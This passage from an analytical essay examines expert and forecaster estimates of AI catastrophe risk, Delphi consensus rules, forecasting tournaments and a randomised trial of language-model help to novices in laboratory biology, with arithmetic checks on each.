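Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the experts' answers changed between rounds, so readers of the article cannot tell whether the 21.5 per cent was there from the start or emerged after feedback. The public dashboard, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, shows only third-round data. The researchers say they have posted all their data online, so others could calculate the change.

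The published comments show that some experts changed their answers because of others' reasons. One raised their scores after reading the argument that races between companies underlie many severe harms. Another raised a rating for the education sector from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable" and explained the change in detail. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers chose these excerpts partly for their clarity and variety, so the excerpts don't show how common each response was.

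### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A reader may want to combine the 24 probabilities. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10 per cent and six at 5, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1 - 0.90^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 0.89.$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way. They never asked for the combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the event would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, are mostly causes of the rest. (A supplement to the article nevertheless describes the 24 risks as designed to be mutually exclusive.)

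However strongly the risks are correlated, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, and the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level is the sum of their individual probabilities of doing so.

| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent | 89% | 78% |
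| Lowest possible chance, if they overlap as much as possible | 21.5% | 12% |
| Expected number of risks that reach catastrophe | 2.1 | 1.45 |

The table uses 10 or 5 per cent for each risk in the first and last rows, so those figures are slight underestimates. They also combine answers from different groups of raters, so no single expert necessarily holds all these beliefs.

Correlation can lower the chance of at least one catastrophe only if catastrophes come in clusters. If that chance is 21.5 per cent but the expected number is 2.1, an average of about ten of the 24 risks must reach the catastrophic level together whenever one does ($2.1/0.215 \approx 9.8$). A dictatorship that used AI for surveillance and propaganda could produce such a cluster, because it could count under power centralisation, disinformation, loss of privacy and several other headings. If such clusters seem unlikely,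 either the panel puts the chance of at least one catastrophe well above 21.5 per cent, or many of its separate estimates are too high. The organisers could have learned which by asking each expert how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe.

### Agreement at the ends of the scale

Saeri and colleagues set a consensus threshold for the ratings of which groups are vulnerable to each risk and which are responsible for addressing it, but not for the probabilities. Panellists gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. An item reached consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it.

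When the experts rated how vulnerable different groups are, such as AI users and developers, they reached consensus on 81 per cent of items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), compared with 14 per cent of items with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the difference comes from the rule for defining consensus.

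An item can have a median of 5 only if more than half of the answers are 5, so any item with that median is already close to the 60 per cent requirement. An item can have a median of 3 with far fewer answers of 3. The scale also hides disagreement at the top, because experts who would rate an item above 5 have to choose 5.

Suppose that experts' opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that each expert chooses the nearest available number. The table shows the answers of 100 such experts when their average opinion is 3 and when it is 5.

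| | Average opinion 3 | Average opinion 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 7, 24, 38, 24, 7 | 0, 1, 6, 24, 69 |
| Exactly on the median | 38% | 69% |
| Within one point of it | 87% | 93% |
| Consensus? | No | Yes |

The underlying disagreement is the same for both items, but only the second passes. Under this model, an item centred on 3 reaches consensus only if the standard deviation is below 0.59 points, while an item centred on 5 can reach it with a standard deviation of up to 1.17. An item at the top of the scale can therefore pass with almost twice as much disagreement.

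The article also gives three different versions of the rule. The supplement requires more than 50 per cent of answers to be on the median instead of 60, and any item with a median of 5 meets this lower threshold automatically. The captions mention only the 90 per cent condition. The article does not make clear which version produced the figures of 81 and 14 per cent, but all three favour items centred on 5. Experts may well also agree more about extreme cases, but these percentages can't show how much more.

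### Specialists and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues defend their choice of specialists on the grounds that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They concede that specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. (The next section covers how accurate each group has been.)

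This defence works better for the ranking of the risks than for the percentages. A specialist may know that one danger is worse than another without knowing whether its probability is 2 or 20 per cent. But even the ranking is weak at the top, where the first five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these. Saeri and colleagues note that the comparison is difficult because their definition of catastrophe started at one million deaths, while one tournament required 800 million. This difference must explain some of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question.

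The paper also describes the panel's estimates as broadly consistent, "within an order of magnitude", with those on forecasting platforms. It cites a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the panel's, but its threshold for financial losses is twice as high. An order of magnitude is also a wide margin, since it would count a forecast of 2 per cent as roughly consistent with the panel's 20 per cent.

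The size of the error matters because the researchers base a policy argument on the figures. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established risk-management frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The article argues similarly, citing American dam safety guidelines, among others. But engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, whereas the panel's probabilities, according to a footnote in the article, are expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The footnote also describes 10 per cent as only a reference level.

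The case for acting does not depend on the exact figure, because even a 2 per cent chance of a million deaths would justify a great deal of caution. But a government deciding whether to spend money on testing models or on protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would need an estimate of what each would achieve, and the panel gave only one estimate for everything its members had imagined.

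## Expert forecasts on AI risk that could be scored

The panel of 272 gave probabilities for harm by 2030, so nobody can score its answers yet. The dates for some other AI forecasts have already passed. Many of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists and superforecasters the same dated questions and later compares their answers with what happened.

### Four months of argument in 2022

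Between June and October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

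Despite these rewards, the two groups hardly converged on the long-run risks, whereas Delphi panellists often converge after seeing the median once. People may hold their answers more firmly when they know their answers will be scored, but the tournament had no comparison group to test this.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

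The groups differed despite their equal scores. The first four rows of the table give the probability each group assigned to AI achievements that later happened, and the last two give median estimates for climate technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
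| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On all six questions, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may expect a lot from their own field, much as doctors give high ratings to the operations they perform, and AI happened to progress quickly. If so, their better record on AI is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

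The four AI results are also not separate tests, because all four depended mostly on how fast language models would improve. The specialists gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. Treated as a single test, the results favour the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

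Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. A panel judging a new safeguard can't use that rule, because there is no trend to extend.

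The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions, as Cooke's method does, would therefore have changed the tournament's risk estimates very little. Either skill at short-run questions is of little use for long-run ones, or good forecasters disagree about the long run as much as everyone else does. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

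### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions concern later years, but AI has already passed some of the levels that panellists forecast for the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points,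 but the median forecast for 33 per cent was still about five years too late.

Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is a writer and a LEAP panellist. The FrontierMath forecast below is Todd's own and was higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
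| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd estimates that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run LEAP, had noted that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings. Company heads profit when people believe that AI will soon be very powerful, which is a fair reason to discount what they say. But they also see unreleased models before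 anyone else, and on these questions that knowledge seems to have affected their accuracy more than their financial interest did.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, so this test is less systematic than the tournament. Forecasters also got some things right. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

A forecast can be badly timed without being refuted. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of a million dollars each. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If an expert had spread the 60 per cent evenly over 15 years, so that each year carried the same chance $h$, then

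$$1-(1-h)^{15} = 0.6, \qquad h \approx 0.06.$$

The expert would have given the first year about a 6 per cent chance. A single unlikely event proves little about calibration, but forecasters also gave low probabilities to AI's results in the tournament, and the errors were in the same direction.

Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all the questions, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Because variances add, the whole panel's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, times that of a typical member. The median expert's range therefore understates the panel's uncertainty.

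Some LEAP questions have no answer outside the panel's own judgement. One asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, and the first report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after readers objected. The score on such a question measures how well a panellist's prediction agrees with the panel's later opinions.

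### Estimating epidemic risk with and without safeguards

None of the questions so far was about a safeguard. The institute came closer in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

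| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines two kinds of safeguard. In this scenario, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the scenario also required AI companies to keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download and alter them.

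These are conditional forecasts, meaning estimates of what will happen if something else does. They are more useful than a vote because a government told that 87 per cent of a panel thinks a safeguard works still doesn't know how much it would reduce the risk. In these forecasts, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk and the safeguards remove 0.85, or about nine-tenths of the increase. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that is 850 expected deaths avoided per year. If a government thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that AI will become this helpful to non-experts, the figure falls to 85, before allowing for the chance of a much deadlier epidemic.

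Subtracting one median from another gives a difference that may not describe a typical expert. An invented panel of three has the same medians as the study.

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.30% | 0.25% | 0.05 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.20% | 0.05 points |
| Expert C | 5.00% | 0.40% | 4.60 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.05 points |

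The median falls by 0.85 points from the first column to the second, although two of the three experts think the safeguards do almost nothing. Organisers can avoid this by first calculating each expert's reduction, then reporting the median and spread of those reductions.

Asking experts for the risk with and without compulsory screening can also mislead. An expert might expect governments to make screening compulsory only after a frightening near miss, and so think that a world with screening is probably more dangerous. That expert could give a higher risk with screening than without it, even while believing that screening helps. To estimate a safeguard's effect, the organiser has to ask experts to imagine the same world twice, changing only the safeguard.

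Nobody has scored these estimates, and it may never be possible. They are for 2028, and most of the scenarios may not occur by then. If one does, the world will either have the safeguards or lack them, so we will see the outcome for only one side of the comparison. The probabilities are also too small to test with a single year of data. If the true risk were 1.25 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in $n$ years would be $0.9875^n$, which falls below 5 per cent only after about 240 years.

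Cheaper forecasts from AI systems won't remove this difficulty. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their ability on some other kinds, including conditional questions, is still uncertain. Few conditional forecasts have been scored, so it is hard to tell whether a person or an AI system is good at them.

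### The virology test that AI passed years early

One of the study's forecasts has been checked against a result. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had told the institute that this ability would multiply the risk by five.

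The experts' answers were at least consistent with one another. If an expert puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI has the ability, then the chance of the ability arriving in time can't exceed 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 1.5 is 0.3. Someone who expected the ability after 2030 would have put that chance low. But once the same expert learned that AI had passed the test, they should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5 per cent.

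A later survey suggests that experts change their forecasts less than they say they will. In the second half of 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. An outbreak now also counted if it did $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the forecasts. The median forecast was again 0.3 per cent. Most of the respondents may have been new, and some may not have heard about the test. Still, the simplest reading is that forecasters see an imagined AI with a top score on a virology test as more dangerous than a real one that people have used for months.

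An organiser can check with little effort whether panellists' conditional forecasts describe their beliefs. If panellists say how a certain result would change their estimates, the organiser can ask for new estimates when the result arrives and see whether they changed as the panellists said they would. This check works even when nobody can test whether the beliefs are true.

### A trial with 153 novices

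The second survey was part of a more direct test, a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the best language models of the time, whose biological safeguards were switched off. The main question was how many people in each group would complete three core tasks within eight weeks.

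Before the trial's results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial's size.

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Ratio |
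|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, especially with AI help. Four of the 77 novices with language models completed all three tasks. If their true chance of success had been 27 per cent, the median forecast, a result this low would occur less than once in a million repeats of the study. At the superforecasters' 16 per cent, it would occur about once in 300. Five of the 76 novices without language models completed all three tasks, which is quite compatible with forecasts of 8 or 12 per cent.

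Whether the trial ruled out the effect implied by the forecasters' medians depends on how the effect is measured. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the ratio between them is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.3 that the medians imply. The difference in percentage points is more precise. By a rough calculation, its interval runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, which excludes the 15 points that the medians imply.

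The trial was also less informative than planned, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Weaker evidence suggested some benefit. People with language models got further on almost every step tracked, and a later analysis that pooled five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

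### Who predicted the trial best?

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or perhaps superforecasters tend to make low forecasts in general, which made them less accurate on AI benchmarks but more accurate here. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. None of their comparisons between groups was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though when they resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

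The order also changes with the question. A safeguard on AI models can only remove the help that AI gives, so the most relevant forecast is the effect of AI and not the success rate. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, the smallest ratio of any group in the table and very close to the 1.4 of the pooled analysis. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Measured in percentage points, the superforecasters come out slightly ahead again, with an expected gain of 8 points against the virologists' 10. (These comparisons have the same weakness as any subtraction or division of medians.)

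So neither generalist superforecasters nor specialists are clearly better at forecasting. They tied overall in the tournament. Specialists did better on AI progress, and superforecasters did better on climate technology and on the novices' success rates. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly noted that superforecasters can rival specialists on some estimates, but left open whether superforecasters can judge how much a model's abilities would help someone with a particular step of a cyberattack.

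### What people believed after the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's result and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The estimates on the follow-up survey also lay much closer together than those on the first, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues attribute the narrowing both to the trial and to the forecasters seeing each other's answers, but the design can't separate the two. The difference matters because narrowing caused by the trial would mean the forecasters had learned something about the world, while narrowing caused by seeing other forecasts may partly be herding, which is common in Delphi panels.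 The loss of the twelve people who dropped out may also have contributed. Showing half of the forecasters only the trial result would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

As in the tournament, accuracy on a question with a known answer was a poor guide to beliefs about risk. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, started with a median risk estimate of 0.18 per cent and ended at 0.10 per cent. Their median was lower than that of the other forecasters, but the difference was tiny compared with the spread of opinion.

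The forecasters also said how the results of future trials would change their estimates. If 25 per cent of people in a repeat trial succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.25 per cent in the earlier study, where experts imagined that AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The two assumptions differ, and the same institute asked both questions, so the match is at best a sign of reproducibility. It may only mean that biosecurity experts have similar intuitions about what "half of novices" implies for risk.

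### Trials with newer models

After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Their record on AI progress and a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND are both reasons to doubt that the rate will change so little.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, including on a planning step that required no manual skill. They counted 31 of the 60 people with language models as failing this step, whereas the original analysis had counted four. Of the 29 who got it right, 12 (41 per cent) went on to complete the task. Poor manual skill was therefore only part of the problem. The 2026 models no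 longer make several of the mistakes that the mid-2025 models made.

The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, since people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Better advice on one step also doesn't guarantee a better result over eight weeks. But the forecasters' 7 per cent seems low for a group with today's models. No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to be public yet, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger effects as something future studies could find.

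A trial's result can go out of date before the trial ends. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the reflections of one of the trial's co-authors, who counted four new leading models during the study. The co-author proposes repeating such trials about every six months, and found it very useful to have recorded predictions beforehand. Otherwise, experts who had expected a large effect could have said afterwards that the result was no surprise. The trial cost $1.9 million, so a panel is still a much cheaper way to get an estimate. Each trial gives organisers a chance to check how accurate panel estimates are.

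### Too low on tests, too high in the laboratory

The experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues mention social science research in which forecasters also tended to overestimate the effects being tested. The trial found a much weaker connection between a model's test scores and a beginner's laboratory performance than people may assume when they read that a model outperforms virologists on a written test.

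This lesson rests on a single trial of practical effects, and it doesn't apply to all such effects. Forecasters underestimated, for example, how much people would use AI at work and pay for it. The overestimate was about a long series of difficult manual tasks, in which one failure ruins the result. Planning a biological attack also depends on every step succeeding, as do some kinds of cyberattack, but fraud and disinformation mostly don't.

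For an estimate of what a safeguard achieves, the two errors pull in opposite directions. Let $q$ be the chance that AI gains a dangerous ability, $u$ the risk this would add, and $s$ the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes. The expected benefit is

$$B = q \times u \times s.$$

With the median expert's figures for influenza, $u$ is 0.95 percentage points and $s$ is about 0.89, so if $q$ is 20 per cent, $B$ is 0.17 points. $B$ would also be 0.17 points if the ability were certain to arrive but added only a fifth as much risk. In that case, a panel that set $q$ five times too low and $u$ five times too high would still get the benefit right, but correcting only one of these errors would make its estimate badly wrong. For instance, an organiser who raised $q$ to 100 per cent after AI passed the virology test, but left $u$ alone, would have multiplied the estimated benefit by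 five.

The tests and the trial provide evidence about $q$ and $u$ but not about $s$, because the participants used models with the safeguards switched off. A trial could measure part of $s$ by adding a group that uses models with the safeguards on. If AI gives novices little help even without safeguards, such a trial would need far more than 153 people to detect how much the safeguards reduce that help. A smaller trial might be enough with newer models that help more. A panel could record its forecasts for all three groups before the trial starts.
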